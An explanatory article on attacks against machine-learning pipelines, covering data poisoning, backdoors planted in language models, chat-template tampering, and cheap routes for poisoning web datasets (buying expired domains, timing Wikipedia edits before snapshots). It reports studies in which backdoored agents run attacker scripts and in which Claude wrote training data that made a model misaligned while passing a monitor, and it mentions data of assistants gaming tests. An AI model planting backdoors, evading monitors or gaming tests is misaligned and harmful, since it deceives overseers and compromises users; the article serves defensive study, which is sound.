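# Security of machine-learning pipelines: data poisoning, model tampering, infrastructure attacks and their defences

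## What a machine-learning pipeline is and where it can be attacked

A machine-learning pipeline is the chain of steps that turns collected data into a trained model and then serves that model to users. Machine learning produces software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a spam filter, for instance, a training program goes through many messages and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, until the model sorts the messages well. A current language model has billions of weights. Hardly any organisation makes everything that goes into such a model. The text comes from the open web, many of the datasets come from other laboratories, volunteers write some of the library code, and the starting model often comes from another developer.

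The security problem comes from that dependence. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first attacks on training data to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. Machine-learning systems are far larger now, and far more strangers could attack their training data.

### The stages, and who can write to them

An artefact is any file that the pipeline produces or consumes: a dataset, a weights file, a configuration file, a software package. For security, it matters who can change each one. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a real pipeline in enough detail to work this out. Apertus is a family of open language models from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the supercomputing centre CSCS. Version 1.5 comes in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion weights, and takes images and audio as well as text.

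The pipeline begins with data collection. Nearly half of the text for the main part of training came from one filtered collection of web pages, and most of the rest came from about a dozen other public datasets of web text, PDFs, code, mathematics and law. Some of the image datasets were only lists of web addresses, and the team downloaded the pictures from those addresses. So the people who can add or change data at this stage include the publishers of the datasets, anyone who can put up a web page or edit a wiki, and anyone who controls a domain on one of the lists.

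Labelling attaches to each example the answer the model should learn, such as "spam" for a message, a caption for a photograph, or the better of two replies. Human annotators do some of this work, but for Apertus 1.5 other models did much of it. Four models from outside developers wrote worked solutions to mathematics problems, another rewrote the replies to dangerous requests, and another judged whether those replies were acceptable. Anyone who can alter a labelling model can therefore alter the labels. A labelling model can also pass on its traits without an attack. In one multilingual dataset, the Apertus team found answers that still contained the name of EuroLLM, an earlier European model, and had other models rewrite them.

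Training runs on a cluster of machines and produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. Engineers, cluster administrators and the maintainers of every library in the training code can all affect it. Xu and colleagues report two accidents that show how loosely even a careful project may manage its files, and an intruder with ordinary staff access could have caused either one on purpose. The team discarded its first run of the smaller model partly because the launch scripts had silently left out the English web, mathematics and code subsets. The data was scattered across personal directories, and no single list recorded what should have been there. Later, in the middle of the project, an automatic clean-up rule on the cluster deleted parts of the prepared text, which the team could regenerate.

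Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, which teaches the model to hold a conversation, refuse some requests and use tools. The main set for Apertus 1.5 had about 3.7 million text examples. Even a small set can strongly affect the model's behaviour. When the Apertus team repeated some instruction examples five times during earlier training, benchmark scores rose but the model's safety behaviour got worse, because it had overfitted to a handful of refusals. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model and publish the result.

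Most open projects store their files on a model hub, a public website for sharing models and datasets. Hugging Face is the largest. A developer can write to its own pages, as can anyone who steals its password. The hub's operator can write to every page, so an intrusion into the hub, such as the one Hugging Face suffered in July 2026, could affect all its users. Most people who run a model on their own machine use compressed copies that volunteers make and upload, rather than the developer's files. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted over 1.8 million files on Hugging Face in GGUF, the usual format for such copies, across about 180,000 repositories.

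In the last stage, loading and serving, a program called an inference engine reads the weights, a configuration file and a chat template, which is a small program that turns a conversation into the single stretch of text that the model reads. The configuration file and template are small but important. A converter that the Apertus team used for evaluations dropped one setting from the configuration, and the converted copies scored worse than the original checkpoints. The service's operator and the developers of the serving software can change any of these files.

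### What the attacker changes

Attacks on a pipeline fall into three classes, according to what the attacker changes.

Data poisoning means adding or changing training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. It needs the least access of the three attacks, since control of a web page that a crawler will visit may be enough. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general, make it wrong about one subject, or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute needed 250 documents to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights.

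Model tampering means changing a model, or the files shipped with it, after training. The attacker edits the weights, fine-tunes the model, or rewrites an accompanying file, and then gets someone to use the altered copy. The attacker can do this without breaking into any system, by publishing the copy on a model hub under a plausible name.

Infrastructure attacks change the software or machines that train and serve the model, such as a popular library, a training script or a server. The attacker may only want to steal passwords from the machine or use its computing power, not to affect the model's behaviour.

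An attack can combine these three classes. An intruder who breaks into a training cluster to edit a dataset has both attacked the infrastructure and poisoned the data, so the defender must repair both. Attacks of all three classes can also be supply-chain attacks, which reach the victim through something the victim obtains from others.

Official documents classify these attacks a little differently. NIST uses "model poisoning" both for malicious models from a supplier and for malicious contributions to federated learning, in which many participants train one model together and send in only their updates. It leaves attacks on the computing platform to conventional cybersecurity. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) issued jointly with agencies from several other countries, treats data, models, software, and infrastructure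 and hardware as separate sources of risk, which is closer to how a defender has to divide the work.

Attackers can pursue the same goal through different classes of attack. NIST lists four goals: making a system unavailable, making it misperform in the attacker's favour, extracting private information, and, for generative models, removing restrictions on misuse. It also grades attackers by knowledge, from "white-box" attackers who know everything about the system to "black-box" attackers who can only send it queries. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input that carries the trigger. An attacker can make the second requirement easier to meet by choosing a trigger phrase that ordinary users will type on their own.

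Several well-known attacks leave a pipeline's datasets, weights and software unchanged, so checking those files for changes will not reveal them. In an evasion attack, the attacker presents an input that an intact model misreads. For example, researchers caused a vision system to misread a road sign by putting black and white stickers on it. Prompt injection places instructions in text that a language model reads while working, such as a web page it has looked up, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Model theft copies the weights or approximates them from a large number of the model's answers. The same hostile text on a web page can be prompt injection when a finished model reads the page to answer a question, and data poisoning when a crawler collects the page for training.

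### Why ordinary software review misses these attacks

A reviewer who suspects a backdoor in conventional software can read the source code, which must contain the hidden condition. In a trained model, the response to the trigger is encoded across billions of weights, and nobody can yet reliably infer a model's behaviour from them. Testing the model from outside helps mainly if the tester happens to try the trigger. NIST accepts that scanning model files addresses some supply-chain risks but concludes that poisoned models require new methods. In the meantime, it suggests treating every model as an untrusted component and designing the application to limit the damage from bad output.

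Model and dataset files can contain programs, though people may mistake them for passive data. Some model formats store instructions for rebuilding the model in memory, and these run when the file is loaded. Some datasets come with a loading script. NCSC-NZ warns that attackers can add malicious code while packaging a model or in an installation or preprocessing script, and that they can hide pieces of malware among the weights, where antivirus software may not scan. Code reviewers tend to skip such files because they consider them "only data", and data scientists aren't looking for malware.

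### Hashes, signatures, and the difference between intact and safe

Hashes and digital signatures are the standard tools for checking files. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size, and changing one bit of the file changes the hash. It is designed to make finding two files with the same hash infeasible. To create a digital signature, the signer computes the file's hash and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key, which the signer publishes, can then confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly that file.

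*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and its partners in four countries, recommends that publishers of datasets attach a hash to each item, that users recompute the hash on download and discard anything that doesn't match, and that anyone who revises a dataset sign the revision. Following this advice would have caught the missing subsets in the Apertus run if someone had first listed what belonged there.

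A successful check establishes integrity, meaning that the file matches what someone recorded earlier, but it does not show that the file is harmless. NCSC-NZ likewise cautions that verification compares a file with its source and misses anything done to it before publication. The Apertus team encountered an accidental example in a public dataset of 50 million captioned images, where some captions contained leftover fragments of the instructions an earlier model had received for writing them. The model trained on this dataset occasionally reproduced those instructions, even though every copy of the dataset could have matched the publisher's hash. A check can also fail because of a harmless change, such as a website recompressing its photographs, which changes every hash.

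In official documents, "integrity" can refer to how a system performs as well as to whether its files are unaltered. NIST uses "integrity violation" for an attack that forces a system to misperform, so a model can suffer one even if its hash matches.

### Three hard cases

Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its text twice a month at known times. As NSA points out, a false statement inserted just before a snapshot stays in the published copy even if another editor removes it from the live page minutes later. The edit is data poisoning if the person who made it was aiming at that copy. The same edit by a vandal with no such aim is not an attack under the definition, although a model trained on the snapshot is trained on the same false statement. NCSC-NZ distinguishes low-quality data from poisoning because there is no intent behind it. Checking the snapshot's hash cannot separate the two cases,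 since the false statement was already there when the publisher computed the hash.

The second case is an illustrator who runs her pictures through Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2023, before she puts them on her own website. The pictures look much the same to people, but an image generator that trains on enough of them learns false associations. This meets the definition of data poisoning because she changes the data in order to change the model. She doesn't break into anything, the files are hers, and she could even sign the altered pictures with a genuine signature. We use "attacker" to describe her role, without judging her; whether she has wronged anyone is a matter of copyright and consent.

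An artist could also ask crawlers to stay away. The Apertus team honours such requests, even for pages that others crawled before the owner objected. But where a dataset keeps only the address of an image-hosting service, Xu and colleagues report having no technical means of applying the owner's opt-out. If an artist's work circulates through such services, she may find spoiling the data more reliable than opting out.

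The chat template is the hardest of the three to place. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to the templates of existing models without changing the weights. When a user's message contained a chosen phrase, the new lines inserted hidden instructions at the start of the text the model reads. Across eighteen models, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present, and the researchers measured no loss when it was absent. Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the altered model they uploaded.

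This attack belongs with model tampering because the attacker changed, after training, a file shipped with the model, and the change takes effect in every later conversation that contains the phrase. It also resembles prompt injection, since the payload is a written instruction, and could be called an attack on software, since a template is a program. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes an attack of the same kind and likewise classes it as a backdoor that needs no retraining.

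The attack changes only the template, so a hash of the weights alone would still match. A hash of the whole GGUF file would detect the change if there were an official file to compare it with, but often there isn't, because a volunteer made the GGUF file and the developer never published an equivalent. Fogel and colleagues suggest extracting the template and comparing it with the developer's official version. They concede that companies often edit templates for legitimate reasons, such as adding a safety rule or their own instructions, and the comparison would flag those edits too. Even the official Apertus template inserts a short default instruction when a conversation lacks one, using a mechanism similar to the attack's. Someone therefore has to read the inserted text to judge whether what it tells the model to do is malicious.

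## How poisoned training data changes a model

Training searches for the weights that best fit the data, so an attacker who controls some of the data can change the result of the search. Let D be the clean training data and θ (theta) the model's weights. The loss L(θ; D) is a number that grows as the model's predictions on D get worse, and ordinary training looks for the θ that makes it smallest. A poisoner adds a set of examples P, and the same search then returns

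θ(P) = the θ that minimises L(θ; D + P).

The attacker has a separate goal, measured by a second function A(θ), which might be the model's error rate or the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. The attacker chooses the set P of at most k examples that makes A(θ(P)) largest.

Under this definition, the training procedure correctly returns the weights that best fit the data it received, so nothing in the training code looks wrong. Attackers seldom find the optimal P that the definition describes, because scoring one candidate exactly requires training a model on it. In most of the language-model experiments below, researchers wrote the poison using a fixed method, trained once, and measured the effect.

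### A threshold that moves

A toy spam filter is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the filter gives every message a score, and its training data holds 100 ordinary messages that score 0 and 100 spam messages that score 10. The filter takes the mean score of each class and puts its threshold midway between the two means, at 5. Anything above the threshold counts as spam. (The mean is the number with the smallest total squared distance to the points, so taking a mean is already a case of minimising a loss.)

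An attacker now adds five messages that score 100 to the training data, labelled "ordinary". The ordinary class then has 105 messages and a total score of 500, so its mean rises to 4.76 and the threshold moves to (4.76 + 10) / 2 = 7.38. The filter now lets through a spam message that scores 7, which it used to catch.

| Clean ordinary messages (score 0) | Poison messages (score 100) | Mean of the "ordinary" class | Threshold |
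|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 | 4 | 3.85 | 6.92 |
| 100 | 5 | 4.76 | 7.38 |
| 100 | 12 | 10.71 | 10.36 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.50 | 5.25 |

With five poison messages, the filter still sorts all 200 original messages correctly. Someone who tests it on mail like the training mail will measure 100% accuracy and see nothing wrong. Four messages would have been one too few for a spam message that scores 7. With twelve, the threshold passes 10, the filter lets all the spam through, and accuracy falls to 50%. The attacker could also use a single message that scores 500, which moves the threshold slightly further than five that score 100, because there is no limit to how far one extreme point can drag a mean. (A filter built on medians would have stayed at 5.)

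In the last row there is ten times as much ordinary mail, and the same five messages move the threshold by only a quarter of a point. The attacker would need fifty to get back to 7.38. Here clean data dilutes the poison, so the effect depends on the poison's share of the total. Much of the research on language models assumed this and described attackers by the percentage of the training data that they controlled, but that percentage turns out to be a poor guide for backdoors.

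### What attackers aim for

The attacker who adds twelve messages makes the filter useless for everybody. Attacks that lower accuracy this way can be as crude as label flipping, which gives training examples the wrong labels. These attacks are also the easiest to notice, because the model's owner sees the accuracy drop.

The attacker who adds five messages may care only about the message that scores 7. An attack on one chosen input needs no trigger and barely changes overall accuracy, but the attacker has to know the target before training starts. The attack can also affect other inputs. In the toy filter, every other spam message that scores between 5 and 7.38 also gets through.

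A backdoor lets the attacker choose, after training, which inputs to affect by adding the trigger to them. The toy filter cannot contain a backdoor, because training adjusts only one threshold. If the filter also checked messages for some odd word, poisoned data could train it to pass any message with that word and treat all other mail as before. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, where they write that label flipping degrades performance overall, while a backdoor preserves accuracy on clean inputs. The triggers in their survey include faint patterns in images, particular words, whole sentences and a style of writing.

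All the poison so far has a wrong label, which a person checking the data could spot. In a clean-label attack, which may have any of the aims above, every label looks correct. Clean-label backdoors are harder to plant because the network can ignore the trigger. If a photograph of a dog carries the trigger patch and the correct label "dog", for example, the network can learn the label from the dog alone. Turner and colleagues dealt with this in 2019 by weakening the image's natural features (recounted in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). This makes the patch a more useful clue to the label.

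The counterpart of a clean-label attack on a language model is training text that looks harmless to whoever screens it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a monitor similar to those the company uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded. The set-up favoured the attacker, and the monitor is one of several defences, but the result shows that passing a screen is weak evidence of how the data will affect a model.

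After the spam-filter attacks of 2008, Biggio and colleagues poisoned support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier, in 2012. BadNets, by Gu and colleagues, introduced backdoors to neural networks in 2017 with image classifiers that gave the attacker's label whenever a small mark appeared in the picture. Experiments on large language models came later, and many of them measure how much poisoned data an attack needs.

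### How much poison it takes

The toy filter is a fair guide to attacks on general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on data in which a fraction ε of the tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads) was poison. They compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a clean model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's prediction of the next token is on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so higher is worse.

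Their theory starts from a loss that is smooth and has one clear minimum. In that case the weights move in proportion to the poison rate:

θ(ε) − θ(0) ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g

Here g is the difference between the gradients of the poison loss and the clean loss, which measures how differently the two kinds of data would change the weights. H is the curvature of the clean loss, or how steeply it rises around its minimum. The toy filter behaves similarly, with a threshold of 5 + 50ε, where ε is the poison's share of the ordinary class. The damage to quality, however, grows with ε², because the clean loss is flat at its minimum and a small step away raises it very little. Halving the poison rate therefore cuts the damage to a quarter.

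The damage to the models that Halder and colleagues trained was close to a power of ε, but the exponent was fractional rather than the 2 of the square law, and it drifted with model size and length of training. The paper proves that no smooth loss of this kind will generically produce such an exponent. It proposes that rare but informative examples are responsible, though this is still a hypothesis for real language models. Either way, the damage depends on the poisoning rate, so an attacker who adds a fixed number of bad documents does less harm to general quality as the training set grows.

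The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor seems to stay nearly constant as models grow. The main evidence is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute that put the number at 250. Earlier experiments had let the attacker control 0.1% of the training text. For a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in this study. Few attackers could manage that, and it would get harder as models grew.

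The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

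Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during training, without first turning the model into a chatbot. They had each model continue 300 held-out pieces of text, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Random tokens are very hard to predict, so a working backdoor raises perplexity sharply when the trigger is present. They judged that an increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

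The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the increase was above 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents make up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model, so the result hardly changed even though the poison's share fell by a factor of more than 20.

Souly and colleagues tried only three quantities of poisoned documents, so their pass-or-fail results would be the same even if the number needed rose from, say, 120 to 240 across the model sizes tested. But they also tracked the backdoor during training, and models of different sizes acquired it after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, most consistently in the runs with 500. "Near-constant" is therefore a reasonable description up to 13 billion weights, but an extrapolation for larger models.

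Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the greater volume of clean text and keep it from diluting the poison. A simpler reason is probably that almost no clean document in a web-sized corpus contains the trigger, so the clean text holds almost no evidence about what should follow it, and a billion more tokens of clean text add almost none. In the toy filter, clean data does dilute the poison because every clean message enters the same average.

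A second set of experiments checked that the result wasn't limited to backdoors that produce gibberish. The team took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had published its intermediate checkpoints, and resumed its training with poisoned examples that made it switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. As the poison rate varied from 0.1% to 5%, attack success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The timing of the poisoning also made little difference. Checkpoints from a quarter of the way, half of the way and almost all of the way through the original training all learned the backdoor after about four batches containing only poisoned examples.

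The attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into the same batches. A model updates its weights once per batch, so dense packing spreads the same amount of poison over fewer updates, and the researchers suspect that the number of updates partly determines whether the attack works. Poison scattered thinly across the web wouldn't be concentrated in this way.

Fine-tuning experiments showed the same pattern. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The team repeated the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through its public fine-tuning service. For the language-switching backdoor, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success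 rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In a formula fitted to these runs, the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so a hundredfold larger dataset raises the number needed for 80% success by about a sixth. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well.

The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. With GPT-3.5-turbo and 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack success rate above 80% from 20 to 90.

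Ordinary testing would not have revealed these backdoors. One backdoored Pythia model scored within about a percentage point of the original on seven standard benchmarks. Just after poisoning, some phrases that resembled the trigger also set off the backdoor. Further clean training quickly stopped this, but the real trigger kept working. If an attacker's poison happens to come early in training, the backdoor therefore ends up more precise, and a tester is less likely to set it off by chance.

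### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Further clean training weakens a backdoor, but at very different speeds. In the Pythia runs, the success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining. It fell faster for some mixtures of poison than for others, although all had started near 100%, and Souly and colleagues declined to generalise from their three cases. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 later clean examples brought the success rate close to zero.

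A small experiment simulated safety training by fine-tuning poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for teaching a model to respond properly to bad requests. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia the rate dropped almost to zero. But this training set targeted exactly the behaviour that the backdoor produced. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't build such a set on purpose, and will have one only if the normal training data happens to cover that behaviour.

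The study has two acknowledged limits. Its backdoors were simple, and it did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the full, realistic sequence of training that turns a raw model into a product. That sequence usually has three parts. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of good answers. Preference training, often by direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers in which one is better. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for completing tasks.

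In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then took each model through all three stages using only clean data. The finished models were agents that write commands for a computer's terminal. The backdoor made them issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, which gives the attacker control of the user's machine.

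The backdoor survived. In one version, the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name, which a user there might type without any help from the attacker. With that trigger, the largest model issued the malicious command for 92.7% of requests when given 32 tries at each, and in about half of single tries. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the 32-try rate was 10.5%, and it ranged from 4% to 20% across otherwise identical training runs. On ordinary test requests without a trigger, the poisoned models never issued the command, and their benchmark scores matched those of clean models.

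Later training may not remove a backdoor. In these experiments, the backdoor often became visible only after supervised fine-tuning, because until then the model had not learned the format in which an agent receives requests. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the success rate rose from 30% after pretraining to 92% after clean fine-tuning. Larger models were also more vulnerable. With the same amount of poison, the file-path trigger worked on 13% of requests at 0.6 billion weights and on 52% at 1.7 billion.

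Poison made up 0.1% of the data in these runs, hundreds of times the share that 250 documents would, so the results do not show that 250 documents are enough to compromise a finished product. Hu and colleagues also tested the rare-string trigger with poison at 0.0005% of the data, or 2,500 short documents. In a single run, the backdoor still worked on 1.4% of requests after all the clean training. The poison came to about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 longer documents that Souly and colleagues used. A similar volume of poison therefore left only a trace of a more complicated backdoor in a finished 4-billion-weight agent.

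Other results from 2026 point the opposite way. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison that favours one named entity over another, without a backdoor. Before fine-tuning, the poison shifted models of all sizes by similar amounts. After fine-tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept under 15%. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poison in 2% of the supervised fine-tuning data gave a 1.7-billion-weight model a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, but clean preference training then disabled it. In the agent experiments, by contrast, preference training had changed almost nothing (92.0% before, 91.3% after).

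These results may be compatible. Later training seems to remove a planted behaviour only when the training examples bear on that behaviour. The agents' preference training covered harmless conversation, not file paths or downloads, whereas the simulated safety training dealt directly with German replies. Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, which Souly and colleagues discuss, also fits this explanation. A gibberish backdoor from pretraining survived both supervised and preference training, but one that unlocked harmful answers, which safety training targets, mostly did not. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the studies also differ in model size, quantity of poison and training recipe. If the explanation is right, the backdoors most likely to reach users are those whose effects the developer did not think to train against.

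### When clean data strengthens the poison

So far clean data has either diluted the poison or made little difference, but Clarke and colleagues found cases in which adding clean data switches a backdoor on. They worked with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and built on subliminal learning, an effect in which a model picks up a trait from another copy of itself through data that has no visible connection to the trait.

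Researchers told one copy of a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. It produced 5,000 lists of integers that contained no German. A fresh copy fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German, whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for users with other names or no name, and fine-tuned another fresh copy on the combined set. That copy answered in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

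The extra training time doesn't explain it. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4%. In datasets of 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and absent when none or all of them were.

Their explanation is a regression with two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so the data can't settle which of them goes with German. Training favours solutions that change the model little, and connecting German to the task, which is by far the larger feature, takes the smaller change. Ordinary conversation contains no number lists, so the trait never shows. Clean lists break the tie. They contain the task without any German,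 which leaves the name as the only feature that can account for it. With m poisoned and n clean examples, the share of the trait that appears in conversations containing the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/(a + q·n)).

The constants a and c describe how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour on the task and on the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger than a. The number q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. The measured figures were 0% and 72%. This agreement proves little about the formula, because the constants were chosen to illustrate the effect.

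The formula's qualitative predictions are better evidence, and experiments confirmed them. Removing the names from all the prompts eliminated the German answers in all nine settings tested. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data also eliminated the effect. However much clean data there was, the model needed about 500 poisoned lists before it began to learn the backdoor. But the formula cannot explain why another model, Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data.

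A backdoor trigger can spread to classes that never carried it in training, even without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, including 500 poisoned images in which a digit from 0 to 4 had a white patch in the corner and the label 7. When they added the patch to 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which had never carried it in training, the network read 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5%, while adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered it to 6.2%. The increase therefore came from the contrast between the clean and poisoned digits, not from the extra data alone.

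This need not contradict the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found. In their pretraining runs, every poisoned document sat among a vast number of clean ones, so the contrast between the two was always present and more clean text added little. The new effect concerns poison that is too weak or ambiguous to work by itself. The evidence comes mostly from fine-tuning two small language models on poison that the researchers made for the purpose, nearly always with a method that trains only a small set of added weights. It is unknown whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

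A developer who checks an outside supplier's dataset by fine-tuning a model on it can miss harm that appears when the same kind of data is mixed with harmless examples. Clarke and colleagues effectively ran this check on a set of examples in which an assistant games the test it is being graded on, each under an instruction to do so. A model trained on those examples alone gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same instruction, against 4.3% for the untrained model, a difference that a reviewer could easily have let pass. The rate rose to 15.7% when only a fifth of a training set of the same size consisted of such examples and the rest were harmless answers to similar tasks.

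## How poisoned data gets into training sets

In the experiments above, researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. An outside attacker first has to get it there, and most research on poisoning assumed that this was possible. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) described two cheap ways to do it, one for image datasets and one for Wikipedia. Most of the paper's measurements date from 2022 and 2023, so the prices and percentages below are historical.

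### Buying expired domains

LAION-400M contains the web addresses and captions of about 400 million pictures, but not the pictures themselves. Some of the image datasets behind Apertus 1.5 have the same format. Distributing only a list spares the publisher the cost of storing the pictures and the legal trouble of redistributing them. Anyone who wants to train on such a dataset has to download the pictures, perhaps years after the publisher looked at them.

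Owners lease domain names, and when a lease lapses, anyone can buy the name and serve a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the downloader see different things at the same address. The attacker can't change the captions, which are in the published list. But the attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every download after the purchase gets the new picture.

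Researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres in both May and August 2022, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010. Because some of these domains were not for sale and prices varied, the researchers calculated how many images an attacker could control by first buying the domains with the lowest price per image. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. New datasets were also vulnerable. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

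Buying domains that host a dataset's pictures helps an attacker only if people are still downloading the dataset. To check this, the team bought six domains from each dataset, answered every request with a "not found" error, and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's pictures on their domains, and if those pictures made up at least half of its requests there. Even by this strict count, they could have poisoned over 800 downloads in about six months.

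They then tested the effect on a local copy of LAION-400M, so that nobody else would download the poisoned data. They chose ten labels, such as "apple", and for each one found 1,000 captions that contained the word and whose pictures were on domains for sale. For each label, they replaced these pictures with one unrelated picture, then trained a model that matches images to text. The model gave the unrelated picture the attacker's label in six of the ten cases. A similar attack used captions that the dataset marked as unsafe, and made the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a harmless picture as explicit in nine cases out of ten. Each attack changed 0.00025% of the dataset. The 60% success rate is rough because it comes from only ten targets in one trained model, but the test showed that an attacker can use captions that someone else wrote.

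### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

The second method, frontrunning poisoning, which NSA warns about, is to edit Wikipedia just before a snapshot is taken. Developers rely on these snapshots because Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time would rarely end up in a snapshot.

Knowing the date isn't enough, because a snapshot of the English Wikipedia took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, and each went through its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers, at almost the same pace every time. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, published the start time as it happened. An attacker could therefore estimate the time t at which the program would reach an article:

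t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t′₀)

Here t₀ is the start of the current snapshot, t′₀ is the start of the previous one, and t′ is the time at which the previous one reached the article. If the program reached the article nine hours after starting last time, it should take about nine hours this time. Wikimedia did not publish t′, but it could be estimated from the public edit history. The program must have reached the article between the last edit included in the snapshot and the first one left out, and edits to neighbouring articles narrowed the range further. Most predictions were within 30 minutes of the team's best estimate of the actual time, though that estimate was itself uncertain by up to about half an hour.

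To poison a Wikipedia snapshot, an attacker must edit an article before it is copied, but late enough that nobody is likely to revert the edit first. From 18 months of edit history, Carlini and colleagues found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. Combining this with the errors in predicting when each article is copied, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. By that estimate, one well-timed edit to an average article has a 6.5% chance of getting into the snapshot. Wikipedia would block anyone who tried to vandalise every article, but an attacker who cares about only a few can try each one several times. The team based the estimate on past data and made no edits of their own.

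The estimate was higher than for English in 22 of the 35 other languages examined, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Models for these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia, since there is less other text.

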